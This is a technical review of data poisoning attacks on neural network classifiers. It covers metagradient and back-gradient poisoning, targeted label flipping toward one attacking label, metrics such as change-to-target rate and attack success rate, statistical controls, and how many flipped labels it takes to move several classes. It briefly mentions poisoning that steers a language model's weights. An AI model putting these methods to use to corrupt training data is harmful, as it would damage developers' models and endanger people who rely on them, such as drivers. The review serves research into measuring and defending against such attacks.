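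Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested back-gradients on MNIST without cutting the training data to 1,000 images. They added poisons equal to 3% of the clean training data and aimed to cause errors of any kind. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, and the computing time for each attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradients | Lu and colleagues' own attack |
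|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax without hidden layers | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

The back-gradient attack took about 90 days of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Lu and colleagues considered that it needed too much computing to try on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In a separate comparison on 1s and 7s, they kept the proportion of poisons at 3% and found that the attack weakened as the training set grew.

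Their own attack is faster because a separate network produces all the poisons at once. It also uses the older matrix-based slope, with conjugate gradients to avoid inverting the matrix. More recent attacks use both this older approach and back-gradients.

### Metagradients

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most effective recent version of working back through training. A metagradient is the slope of some measurement of the finished model with respect to a choice made before training, such as a step size, the weight of a training example, or the value of a pixel in a poisoned image. For a poisoned image's pixel, the metagradient is the same quantity that back-gradients estimate.

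Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves the state of training at a few points and retrains from the nearest one whenever it needs a state in between. It does not undo training steps because, as they point out, plain gradient descent is not reversible and reversing a training run causes numerical precision problems. REPLAY divides the run into *k* segments and saves the start of each. Beginning with the last segment, it divides again until it has *k* consecutive states in memory and can work back through them. For a run of *N* steps, the number of states in memory grows as *k* log<sub>*k*</sub> *N*, and the algorithm runs through training 1 + log<sub>*k*</sub> *N* times. With 1,024 steps and *k* = 32, that is about 64 saved states and three training runs. The result is exact if each replay repeats the original run precisely, including the order of the data.

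A metagradient can be useless even when it is computed exactly. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients were often infinite for standard training procedures, because tiny changes to the data changed the model erratically. They therefore looked for small modifications that made training respond more smoothly, such as widening the network, reordering some of its layers and scaling down its final scores. These modifications reduced accuracy only slightly.

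Their poisoning experiment used CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, with anything that was still a valid image. Unlike in 2017, the attacker optimised all the poisons together and could change their labels as well as their pixels. Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier attack, under the same limits on pixel values, lowered it by less than one point. (Its inventors had reported a larger drop, but without those limits.)

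An attacker usually can't make the developer use an especially smooth training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues tested the same poisons with a standard one. Accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This is much stronger evidence that a small share of poisons can seriously damage a neural network than the 2017 test on three digits.

The attack was error-generic, however. The attacker maximised the average loss on correctly labelled validation images, and Engstrom and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which does not show which wrong labels the model gave. The method works with any measurement of the model that changes smoothly with the parameters, including *J*, so an attacker could replace the average loss with *J* and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with several victim classes, so it is unknown whether 2.5% poisoning could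 control which wrong labels the model gives as effectively as it causes errors.

### More specific goals since 2025

Other researchers have since used metagradients for very specific goals. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training a second model on the paraphrases would have a chosen effect. In one experiment, the paraphrases changed the second model's weights so that a small patch of them formed a QR code. The full metagradient mattered, since the paraphrases did not have the desired effect when the researchers used a simpler kind of training step in the calculation, for which a one-step metagradient reduces to a common approximation. These experiments show that training data can control a model in fine detail, although none of them moved examples from one class to another.

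In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model give a particular wrong label, but for only one image at a time. They altered the pixels of the 100 most influential of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept their labels. They calculated the changes with an approximation to the older matrix-based slope, not with metagradients. They then repeated only the last of ten rounds of training, using the altered data. Across 2,000 runs, one for each pairing of 200 test images with the ten possible labels, the model predicted the attacker's label 37% of the time, up from 10%.

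For each image, the model already predicted one of the ten labels, so one run in ten began with the attacker's label in place, which gives the starting figure of 10%. If those 200 predictions stayed the same, the attack changed the prediction to the attacker's label in about 30% of the other 1,800 runs. It raised the probability of that label in every run, but in most runs the increase was too small to change the prediction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that the method changes behaviour reliably only in image models, and that its effects on language models fade with longer training.

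An attack that succeeds on single images will not necessarily succeed on a whole class. *Infusion* computes a separate set of 100 altered images for each test image, whereas an attacker who wants the model to misclassify all stop signs needs one set of poisons that works on photographs not yet taken. Some of those photographs will also be harder to get misclassified than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* ran an established one-image attack on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, and the attack's success rate varied substantially from one plane to the next.

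## How bias toward the attacking label is measured on held-out data

To measure how far an attack has shifted a class's predictions, researchers train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then compare their predictions on the same held-out examples. They count how many more mistakes the poisoned model makes and how many of its predictions have moved to the attacking label.

Suppose a developer tests two versions of the four-class road-sign classifier on 100 held-out signs of each kind. One version learned from clean data. The other learned from data that an attacker had poisoned to push stop signs (A) and yield signs (B) toward speed limits (T). No-parking signs (C) are bystanders. Each cell gives the clean model's count and then the poisoned model's (the numbers are invented):

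| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stop) | 90 → 50 | 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | 4 → 40 |
| B (yield) | 3 → 4 | 88 → 67 | 3 → 4 | 6 → 25 |
| C (no parking) | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 90 → 87 | 5 → 8 |
| T (speed limit) | 2 → 1 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 95 → 97 |

In the formulas below, *n<sub>kj</sub>* is the number of held-out examples of class *k* that the clean model labels *j*, and *n′<sub>kj</sub>* is the same count for the poisoned model. *N<sub>k</sub>* is the number of examples in class *k*, and *N* is the total.

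### From overall error to the confusion matrix

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues measured their attack by the overall error, the share of all held-out examples that the poisoned model gets wrong:

$$\text{error} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n'_{kk}$$

In the example, the error rises from 9.25% to 24.75%. It would rise by the same amount if the new mistakes were unrelated to T.

Averages over classes have the same weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports accuracy alongside macro-recall, macro-precision and macro-F1. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the model recognises, and precision is the share of a label's predictions that are correct. F1 combines the two, and "macro" means every class counts equally in the average. When the researchers flipped labels at random, macro-F1 fell along with accuracy, which they took as a sign of broad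 damage rather than damage to a few classes. But accuracy and macro-F1 also fall together in the road-sign example, from 90.75% to 75.25% and from 90.8% to 75.0% respectively, even though nearly all the damage there is to two classes. Random flips probably did cause broad damage in that study, but these averages can't establish it.

Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore subtracted the clean model's confusion matrix from the poisoned model's:

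$$\Delta_{kj} = n'_{kj} - n_{kj}$$

For stop signs, the four differences are −40, +2, +2 and +36. They add up to zero because every sign that the model no longer recognises gets another label. The negative difference measures the loss of correct predictions, and the positive ones show which labels the signs received instead. For the attack that turned 8s into 3s, the test error was also calculated using the attacker's labels instead of the true ones, so this error fell as the attack succeeded.

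The full table of differences contains more information than any of the measures below, but it is hard to summarise. Ten classes give 100 differences, and a thousand give a million. The differences are also net. If five no-parking signs were newly classified as "speed limit" and two others no longer were, the table would show only +3.

### Recall and the errors a clean model already makes

Tolpegin and colleagues used smaller summaries for their label-flipping attacks. The first was the recall of each class:

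$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{n'_{kk}}{N_k}$$

Changes in recall were grouped into three parts: the victim class, the attacking label's own class, and the sum over all other classes (the bystanders). This separates harm to the victims from harm to the bystanders. In the road-sign example, recall falls by 40 points for stop signs, 21 for yield signs and 3 for no-parking signs, and rises by 2 for speed limits. A sum over several bystanders can be misleading because a gain of 10 points in one class cancels a loss of 10 in another.

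Like the error rate, recall does not show which wrong label the model gives. Tolpegin and colleagues inferred the direction of the errors from the pattern of changes. This inference is reasonable for an attack that relabels one class as another, but it is less direct than counting the wrong labels.

Their other measure was a direct count, but only for the clean model. The *baseline misclassification count* is the number of held-out examples of one class that an unpoisoned model labels as another, or *n<sub>kj</sub>* in the notation above. They used it to choose pairs of classes that were easy or hard to tell apart. Of the 1,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 test set, the clean model labelled 200 as cats, but it labelled only 16 of the 1,000 airplanes as birds. Counting the dogs labelled "cat" after an attack without accounting for this baseline would give a 20% success rate even if the attack had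 no effect.

### Change-to-target and change-from-target

Zhao and Lao subtracted this baseline when they introduced the *change-to-target rate* (CTT). It measures the rise in the share of a class's examples that get the attacking label, and the overall figure pools all classes except T:

$$\text{CTT}_k = \frac{n'_{kT} - n_{kT}}{N_k}, \qquad \text{CTT} = \frac{\sum_{k \neq T} (n'_{kT} - n_{kT})}{\sum_{k \neq T} N_k}$$

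In the example, CTT is 36% for stop signs, 19% for yield signs and 3% for no-parking signs. Over all three classes, it is 58 out of 300, or 19.3%.

Zhao and Lao designed the overall figure for an attack that aims to push every class toward T, and it suits that purpose. If an attacker has only a few victim classes, the bystanders dilute it. With ten classes of equal size, if the rates for two victim classes rose by an average of 27.5 points and the others did not change, overall CTT would be only 6.1%. A slight drift of all nine other classes toward T could produce the same figure, so the rates for individual classes are needed as well.

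By this formula, an unpoisoned model has a CTT of zero, because it is compared with itself. Yet Zhao and Lao describe one CTT as rising "from 10%" to about 60% on ten-class data. The 10% would make sense if they plotted T's share of all predictions, which is about 10% for a good classifier on ten equally sized classes. So their CTT figures may not all be increases over the clean model.

Zhao and Lao's second measure, the *change-from-target rate* (CFT), is for attacks that try to damage one class and spare the rest. Here "target" means the victim class. The formula is

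$$\text{CFT}_k = \frac{n'_{kk} - n_{kk}}{N_k}$$

This formula subtracts the clean model's recall from the poisoned model's, so a loss should be negative, like the −40% for stop signs. But Zhao and Lao's results table uses the opposite sign. It lists the loss on the victim class as +51.14%, and they interpret its negative entries as improvements. Their 2022 published version has the same formula, so readers need to reverse the sign of either the formula or the table. The table's convention is more natural, because they describe CFT as the percentage of images that the model misclassifies due to the attack.

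With either sign, CFT measures only the change in recall and does not show whether the lost examples went to the attacking label. It also cannot exceed the clean model's recall, as Zhao and Lao note. A class that the clean model recognises 60% of the time can lose at most 60 points.

### Attack success rate

The most common measure in recent work is the *attack success rate*, the share of held-out victims to which the poisoned model gives the attacking label. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a study of vehicle sounds, defines it for one victim class. With a set *V* of victim classes, it becomes

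$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{k \in V} n'_{kT}}{\sum_{k \in V} N_k}$$

In the road-sign example, the poisoned model labels 65 of the 200 stop and yield signs as speed limits, a success rate of 32.5%. The clean model does this to 10 of them, or 5%, so poisoning raises the rate by 27.5 percentage points.

The attack success rate depends on which test examples are included in the denominator. For attacks with triggers, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* counts test examples from every class except T, since the attacker could put the trigger on any of them. By that definition, the road-sign attack would have a success rate of 73 out of 300, or 24.3%, on the same model. Neither definition accounts for genuine speed-limit signs, or for stop signs that the model misclassifies in some other way.

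Two further measures look at all the model's "speed limit" predictions. One is T's share of all predictions, and the other is the precision of T:

$$\text{share}_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n'_{kT}, \qquad \text{precision}_T = \frac{n'_{TT}}{\sum_k n'_{kT}}$$

The clean model predicts "speed limit" for 110 signs and is correct on 95. The poisoned model predicts it for 170 and is correct on 97. The table below compares the measures on the same 400 signs.

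| Measure | Clean | Poisoned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.75% | 75.25% | −15.5 |
| Victims labelled T (attack success rate) | 5% | 32.5% | +27.5 |
| All classes except T, labelled T | 5% | 24.3% | +19.3 (CTT) |
| T's share of all predictions | 27.5% | 42.5% | +15 |
| Precision of T | 86.4% | 57.1% | −29.3 |

The last two rows are useful to someone who sees only the model's answers, such as a driver whose car has just reported a speed limit. But they don't identify the victim classes, and they depend on the mix of signs. If the test set had 10 speed limits instead of 100 and the model's error rates stayed the same, the precision of T would fall from 39% to 12%. T's share of predictions can also rise for harmless reasons, such as the model getting better at recognising genuine speed limits.

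### Separating direction from damage

Damage is the fall in recall, and direction is where the lost examples go. One way to separate them is to calculate what fraction of a class's new errors went to the attacking label:

$$\text{direction}_k = \frac{n'_{kT} - n_{kT}}{n_{kk} - n'_{kk}}$$

The poisoned model correctly classifies 50 stop signs instead of 90. Of the 40 new errors, 36 (90%) are stop signs labelled as speed limits, the attacking label T. If the new errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong labels, about 13 would have gone to T.

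An even spread is a crude standard, because classifiers don't confuse all classes equally. The clean model misclassified 10 stop signs, 4 of them as speed limits. If the attack had only made the same kinds of errors more frequent, about 16 of the 40 new errors would have gone to T, far fewer than the actual 36. The choice of standard would matter much more for a pair such as dogs and cats, since a damaged model would probably call many dogs cats even if nobody had tried to cause that error.

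The fraction is useful only when there are many new errors. For no-parking signs it is 3 out of 3, which could easily be due to chance. It also fails when an attack changes which labels the wrong predictions get without adding errors. If the poisoned model still recognised 90 stop signs but labelled the other 10 as speed limits, recall would not change, the fraction's denominator would be zero, and CTT for stop signs would be 6%. It is therefore best to give the fall in recall and the rise in T predictions side by side.

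### Why accuracy may hardly fall

Accuracy is the average of the recalls, with each class weighted by its share of the test set. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is that share and *r<sub>k</sub>* is the clean model's recall, the clean accuracy is the sum of *q<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub>* over all classes. An attack can at worst reduce the recall of the victim classes to zero. If no other class loses recall, then

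$$\text{fall in accuracy} \;\le\; \sum_{k \in V} q_k r_k \;\le\; \sum_{k \in V} q_k$$

So accuracy cannot fall by more than the victim classes' share of the test set. In the road-sign example, the victim classes make up half the test set, and the clean model recognises 178 of their 200 signs. Accuracy could therefore fall by at most 44.5 points, even if the poisoned model misclassified every stop and yield sign. With one victim class out of ten equal classes, the limit is 10 points, and with one out of a thousand, 0.1 points.

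The actual fall may be smaller, because other classes can improve. A model that predicts "speed limit" more readily will also correctly classify some speed limit signs that it used to miss. Recall on the attacking label's own class rose in all six pairs of classes for which Tolpegin and colleagues report it.

Dahme uses this bound to argue that monitoring overall accuracy cannot reveal attacks on rare classes. The argument is sound, but he states the bound with the victim's share of the *training* data, which is right only if the test data have the same mix. Suppose a class makes up 3% of the training data, but the developer tests all six classes in equal numbers. Misclassifying every example of that class could then lower accuracy by almost 17 points, which would be hard to miss. The bound also holds only when the bystanders are unharmed, not for any attack method as Dahme says, because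 a poorly targeted attack may harm them too. The tighter limit depends on how many of the victims the clean model classified correctly, which Dahme does not report.

### Why the attacker's own images overstate the effect

Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the error on the attacker's validation set is a biased estimate of the true error, because the attacker chose the poisons to raise the error on that set.

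Suppose an attacker tries 20 sets of poisons, each of which would make the classifier label 30% of all stop signs as speed limits, and keeps the set that does best on 100 validation signs. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the 20 results vary independently, the best will typically be 38% or 39%, but the same poisons would still achieve only 30% on new signs. With 2,000 validation signs, the best result would be about 32%. This effect explains why Biggio and colleagues could attribute their higher validation error to a small sample. A small sample by itself only makes a measurement noisy, and selecting the highest values turns that noise into an overestimate.

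Success should also be measured on held-out images when the victim is narrower than a class. In *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) designed poisons using some photographs of a particular car or bird species and measured success on other photographs of it. Witches' Brew, an established attack that normally targets one known image, succeeded on 39% of unseen photographs of a bird species. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, the same attack averaged 79% success on planes when the attacker had the exact test images. The victims and settings differed, so the 40-point gap doesn't show exactly how much testing on known images overstates success, but it is a good reason not to treat success on a known image as success on a class.

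### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

The clean model is a fair control only if it has the same design and training procedure as the poisoned one, including the number of training steps. In Zhao and Lao's experiments, the attacker takes an already trained model and continues training it on poisoned data, and their formulas compare the model before and after this extra training. The difference therefore includes any effect of training for longer. To remove that effect, one would continue training a second copy on clean data for the same number of steps.

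The clean baseline matters more in some experiments than in others. Chen and colleagues report "success" rates for both the clean and poisoned models, and the clean rates are all 1.2% or lower, so subtracting them makes little difference. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* reports that the clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and label. It excludes these from its comparison of attacking labels because they would have counted as successes without any poisoning.

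A second control tests whether an optimised attack does better than label noise. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave random wrong labels to images from the validation set and added as many of them as there were optimised poisons. This control is not enough for an attack with a single attacking label, because adding 60 images labelled T also makes T more common in the training data, which might by itself lead the model to predict T more often. Adding 60 images from random classes, all labelled T, would test this. If the real attack moves the victim classes no further toward T than these random images do, the attacker's choice of images made no difference.

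Average success rates also need a breakdown by victim class. In the road-sign example, the 32.5% average comes from 40% for stop signs and 25% for yield signs, but 65% and 0% would give the same average. An attacker who needs both signs to be misclassified would have failed in the second case.

An average can also hide differences within a class. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tried nine wrong labels for each plane and ran every attack eight times. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the 900 combinations of plane and label succeeded in all eight runs, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their runs. Success also depended on the attacking label. For a selection of birds that were especially easy or hard to classify, the rate was 60% with the least favourable label and 84% with the most favourable. An attacker with several victim classes and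 only one attacking label cannot choose the easiest label for each victim, so an average over all possible labels may not predict how well such an attack would do.

### How much could be chance

Even with fair controls, a few hundred held-out examples give only an approximate answer. For a success rate *p* measured on *m* independent examples, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

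The attack succeeded on 65 of 200 victims, a rate of 32.5% plus or minus 6.5 points. For stop signs alone, the rate was 40% plus or minus 9.6 points.

Since both models are tested on the same signs, a paired test is more informative than comparing two separate percentages. McNemar's test uses only the signs that one model labels T and the other does not. Suppose 38 stop signs changed to T and 2 changed from T to another label, for a net rise of 36. If poisoning had no effect on the direction of change, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 38 to 2 would be less than one in a hundred million.

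The net rise of 3 among no-parking signs could be due to chance. Even in the strongest case for an effect, where three signs move to T and none move away, a fair coin would produce a split that uneven 25% of the time. If five move to T and two move away, it would do so 45% of the time. The developer therefore cannot tell from these 100 signs whether the attack has affected the bystander class. With many bystander classes, a few will appear to move by chance, so the developer should require stronger evidence for each one.

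This test compares two particular trained models, and another pair might differ by more or less. Training starts from random values and usually takes the data in random order, so even two clean models will disagree about some signs. Researchers therefore repeat the whole experiment with several *seeds*, the numbers that set a program's random choices. Suppose five pairs of clean and poisoned models show rises in victim success of 27.5, 22, 31, 25 and 29.5 points. The average is 27, and the usual 95% interval for five results runs from about 22.5 to 31.5. The attack clearly works, but a rival attack that scores 29 may not be any better.

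Tolpegin and colleagues averaged ten runs for each setting in their breakdown of recall, and the largest standard deviation for the victim class was 1.45 points, so the typical fall of 6 points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* uses a single fixed seed and gives no intervals. In one of its experiments, a linear classifier of clothing images had an accuracy of 70.05% with 10% of the labels flipped and 70.65% with 20% flipped. This apparent slight improvement with more poison could be due to chance, because the test set had only 2,000 images, which gives each figure a standard error of about one point before any variation between seeds.

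An interval may also cover only one source of chance. Dahme reports one success rate as 95.7%, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 100% based on three seeds. The interval was evidently cut off at 100%, since the lower end is 7.3 points below the average and a symmetric interval would extend to 103%. It reflects how much the three trained models differed, but not the uncertainty from testing on fewer than 80 held-out recordings of the victim class. To include both, one could repeatedly resample the seeds and the test recordings with replacement and see how much the success rate varies, but three seeds are too few for that to work well.

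## How many changed labels it takes to move several classes

The simplest way to push several classes toward one attacking label is to give some of their training examples that label. How many labels the attacker must change depends on the size of the victim classes and how much they resemble other classes. It also depends on whether the trained model follows the most common label among similar examples or memorises each label separately.

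### The majority rule

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, worked out when wrong labels harm a classifier. They describe the wrong labels with a label-change matrix, which they call a noise transition matrix. Each row is a true class, and the cells give the share of its training examples that carry each label. If an attacker relabels 30% of stop signs (A) and 60% of yield signs (B) as speed limits (T), the matrix is:

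| True class | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Labelled T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (stop) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B (yield) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C (no parking) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T (speed limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the classes do not overlap, so every input can belong to only one class. An ideal learner has unlimited data and always predicts the most common label for each kind of input. Zhu and colleagues proved that such a learner is unaffected exactly when the correct label is the most common one in every row, with no ties. With the labels above, it would still recognise every stop sign but would call every yield sign a speed limit.

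Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call label changes "class-preserving" if they leave the most likely label of every input the same. They give an example that breaks this condition, in which a photograph of a wolf is more likely to be labeled "dog" than "wolf".

The majority rule gives a threshold for any pattern of flips. If the attacker relabels a share *f* of a class and spreads the flips evenly over *m* wrong labels, the correct label keeps a share of 1 − *f* and each wrong label gets *f*/*m*. The wrong labels overtake the correct one when

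$$\frac{f}{m} > 1 - f, \quad \text{or} \quad f > \frac{m}{m+1}$$

If all the flips go to T, *m* is 1 and the threshold is one half. If they are spread evenly over every wrong label, *m* is *n* − 1 and the threshold is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 90% with ten classes. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a small network trained on the ten MNIST digits stayed accurate under evenly spread flips until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then its accuracy collapsed. Both thresholds are one half with two classes, but with three or more, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label needs fewer flips than one who scatters them at random.

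An attack that crosses the threshold can still leave enough information to estimate the label-noise matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) does this from the mislabelled data alone. For each label, the method finds the inputs on which that label is most common and counts the other labels there. It requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other, which is a weaker condition than the majority rule here. Even if 60% of yield signs carry the label T, the label B meets this condition because only yield signs carry it. The error bound contains a factor that rises from 2 with clean labels to 5 with 60% relabelled, and grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. The method assumes that flips depend only on the true class, so an attacker who chooses which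 images to relabel could make its estimate wrong.

### The cost with ten classes of 1,000 examples

The table applies the majority rule to ten non-overlapping classes with 1,000 training examples each. It gives the smallest number of poisons needed to make T the most common label in every victim class.

| Victim classes | Labels to change | Share of all data | Examples to add instead | Share of enlarged data |
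|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | 5% | 1,001 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 15% | 3,003 | 23% |
| 9 | 4,509 | 45% | 9,009 | 47% |

The number of labels an attacker must change is proportional to the number of targeted classes, because each row of the matrix has its own majority and flips in one class don't help move another. An attacker who can change 900 labels can therefore move one class completely, but would move none by dividing the flips equally among three.

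Adding mislabelled examples takes about twice as many examples as relabelling, because all 1,000 correct labels remain and the attacker has to outnumber them. The attacker also needs 1,001 more images of stop signs, though copies would be enough for an ideal learner that only counts labels. The additions make stop signs about twice as common in the training data, so an input that could be either a stop sign or something else now seems more likely to be a stop sign.

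Relabelling also fills T's own class with wrong images. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, study this effect on networks that generate images for a requested label. They define the *total contamination* of T as the share of its training data that really comes from other classes. If the attacker relabels a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of the *N<sub>k</sub>* examples in each victim class *k*, and T has *N<sub>T</sub>* genuine examples, then

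$$\beta = \frac{\sum_k f_k N_k}{N_T + \sum_k f_k N_k}$$

In the ten-class example, β is 33% with one victim, 60% with three and 82% with nine. A *contamination profile* gives each victim's share of the wrong images. For small β, Shah and Ghosh estimate how far the images labelled T have moved from the genuine ones as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta^2\,\chi^2(\bar{P}, P_T)$$

where χ² measures the difference between two distributions, *P<sub>T</sub>* is the distribution of genuine T images, and the other is the average over the victims, weighted by the profile. The difference between this average and *P<sub>T</sub>* is never larger than the average of the victims' separate differences. If stop signs are mostly brighter than speed limits and yield signs mostly darker, for example, mixing them partly cancels the change in brightness. Spreading the same number of flips over several victims can therefore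 make the attack harder to notice from T's images.

But the attacker gains this stealth by flipping fewer labels in each class. Dividing 501 flips among three victim classes keeps β at 33% and relabels only 167 examples in each, far short of a majority. Shah and Ghosh did not test dividing flips this way, since each of their experiments used one victim class and one attacking label.

### Why relabelling one victim can help to move another

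Real classes overlap. A blurred photograph might show a stop sign or a yield sign, and an ideal learner can only choose the more probable one. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the probability that an input belongs to class *k*. If the attacker relabels victims at random within each class, Zhu and colleagues' matrix gives these new label shares for similar inputs:

$$q_k = (1 - f_k)\,p_k \quad \text{for each victim } k, \qquad q_T = p_T + \sum_k f_k\,p_k$$

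T collects labels from every victim class that the input resembles. Take a photograph with probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for T:

| Relabelled as T | A | B | T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
| 30% of A | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | B |
| 30% of A and 30% of B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | T |

Flipping only A's labels to T makes the model predict B instead of T, because B overtakes A before T does. Flipping labels from both A and B to T weakens both competing classes and strengthens T with labels from each.

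Relabelling examples from two classes can take fewer flips than relabelling examples from one. With 1,000 training examples in each class, an attacker who leaves B alone would have to relabel 601 examples of A to get this photograph classified as T. Relabelling 334 examples of A and 167 of B achieves the same with 501 flips, leaving each of the three labels with a share of about one third. This works only for inputs that resemble both A and B. A clear photograph of a stop sign still requires relabelling a majority of A's examples.

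When classes overlap, an attack can also change some predictions by flipping well under half of a class's labels. Suppose an input has probabilities of 0.48 for A and 0.46 for T. Relabelling 3% of A as T changes these to about 0.466 and 0.474, so T becomes the most likely label. Zhu and colleagues proved that if classes may overlap in any way, the only label changes guaranteed to be harmless are those that spread flips evenly over all wrong labels, at the same rate for every class and below the (*n* − 1)/*n* threshold. Flips toward a single label never meet that condition when there are more than two classes. The number of predictions they change depends on how many inputs lie close to a boundary, so no single threshold applies to real data.

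### Choosing which labels to flip

The calculations so far assume random flips within each class, but an attacker can choose which examples to relabel. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that works for any number of classes and does not depend on the developer's model. It groups similar training examples into clusters and relabels half of a cluster's examples plus one, starting with the smallest clusters. This method is an exception to the claim in *BadLabel* (2023) that earlier label-flipping attacks dealt only with simple linear models and two classes.

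In a cluster of 100 images, flipping 51 labels can change the prediction for all 100, so the number of errors can reach almost twice the number of flips. Tavallali and colleagues give the flipped examples the cluster's least common label, but an attacker could use the attacking label T instead. If the clusters are well separated, the attacker could then make an ideal learner misclassify 40% of a class by relabelling about 20% of it. Moving the whole class would still require relabelling about half of it.

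Attackers who accept any error must choose both which examples to relabel and which wrong label to give them. For models with a convex training loss, Lu and colleagues describe a rule that picks the wrong class with the highest score. For neural networks, they say the best choice is unclear and suggest the class with the largest training loss. These rules can pick opposite labels, since a class with a high score has a low loss. With a fixed attacking label, the attacker only has to choose the examples.

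El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, derived an exact rule for softmax regression, the classifier without hidden layers. Their attacker controls the labels of some examples in each round of training and can change a limited number of them. The attacker also has a table Δ that gives the direction in which to push the model's weights, with one row for each class. For an example *x* with the correct label *y*, the gain from changing the label to *c* is

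$$\text{gain} = \Delta_c \cdot x - \Delta_y \cdot x$$

The attacker finds the best *c* for each example and then flips the examples with the largest positive gains until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice of flips pushes the model further in that direction in one round. This holds because each label contributes separately to the training step, so one flip does not change the value of another.

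Their method can target a particular model, in which case Δ is that model's weights minus the current model's. The gain from relabelling a stop sign as T is how much more the desired model favours T over "stop" than the current model does. If the desired model gives the photograph scores of 3 for T and 1 for "stop", and the current model gives 0 and 2, the gain is 2 − (−2) = 4. A sign that the current model already scores as desired has a gain of zero. An attacker who wants only T can fix *c* at T and rank the victims from every class in one list, and the same proof applies.

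El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested only the version of the attack that aims for errors of any kind. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. In a test with two digits, the attacker often did better by flipping a few labels chosen from many examples than by flipping most of a small group. But this attacker sees the model's current state and chooses new flips in every round. Changing 5% of the labels in each round is a much stronger attack than changing a fixed 5% before training starts, so these results do not show how many labels an ordinary attacker would need.

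### Networks that memorise their labels

Large neural networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and when they do, they do not follow the majority rule. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that if 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set are labeled "cat", a network trained until it makes no training errors labels roughly 30% of new dogs as cats and treats the other classes as before. An ideal learner would ignore these flips if dogs and cats did not overlap.

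In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal labeled the training images only as "animal" or "object", and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". The network then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects but mostly still classified other animals as animals, even though the labels had never distinguished cats from other animals. An attack on part of a class can therefore affect mostly that part.

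They proved a version of this result for a much simpler method, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 30% of the dogs are labelled "cat", the nearest dog will have that label about 30% of the time. A majority vote among several neighbours brings the method closer to an ideal learner, as the table shows for random flips in classes that do not overlap.

| Share of victims relabelled as T | Victims labelled T, nearest example | Majority of five nearest | Ideal learner |
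|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

Memorisation makes it easier for an attacker to have some effect with a few flipped labels, but harder to move a whole class. It also means that dividing the flips among several classes no longer reduces their total effect. In the ten-class example, 900 flips would move about 90% of one class or about 30% of each of three classes.

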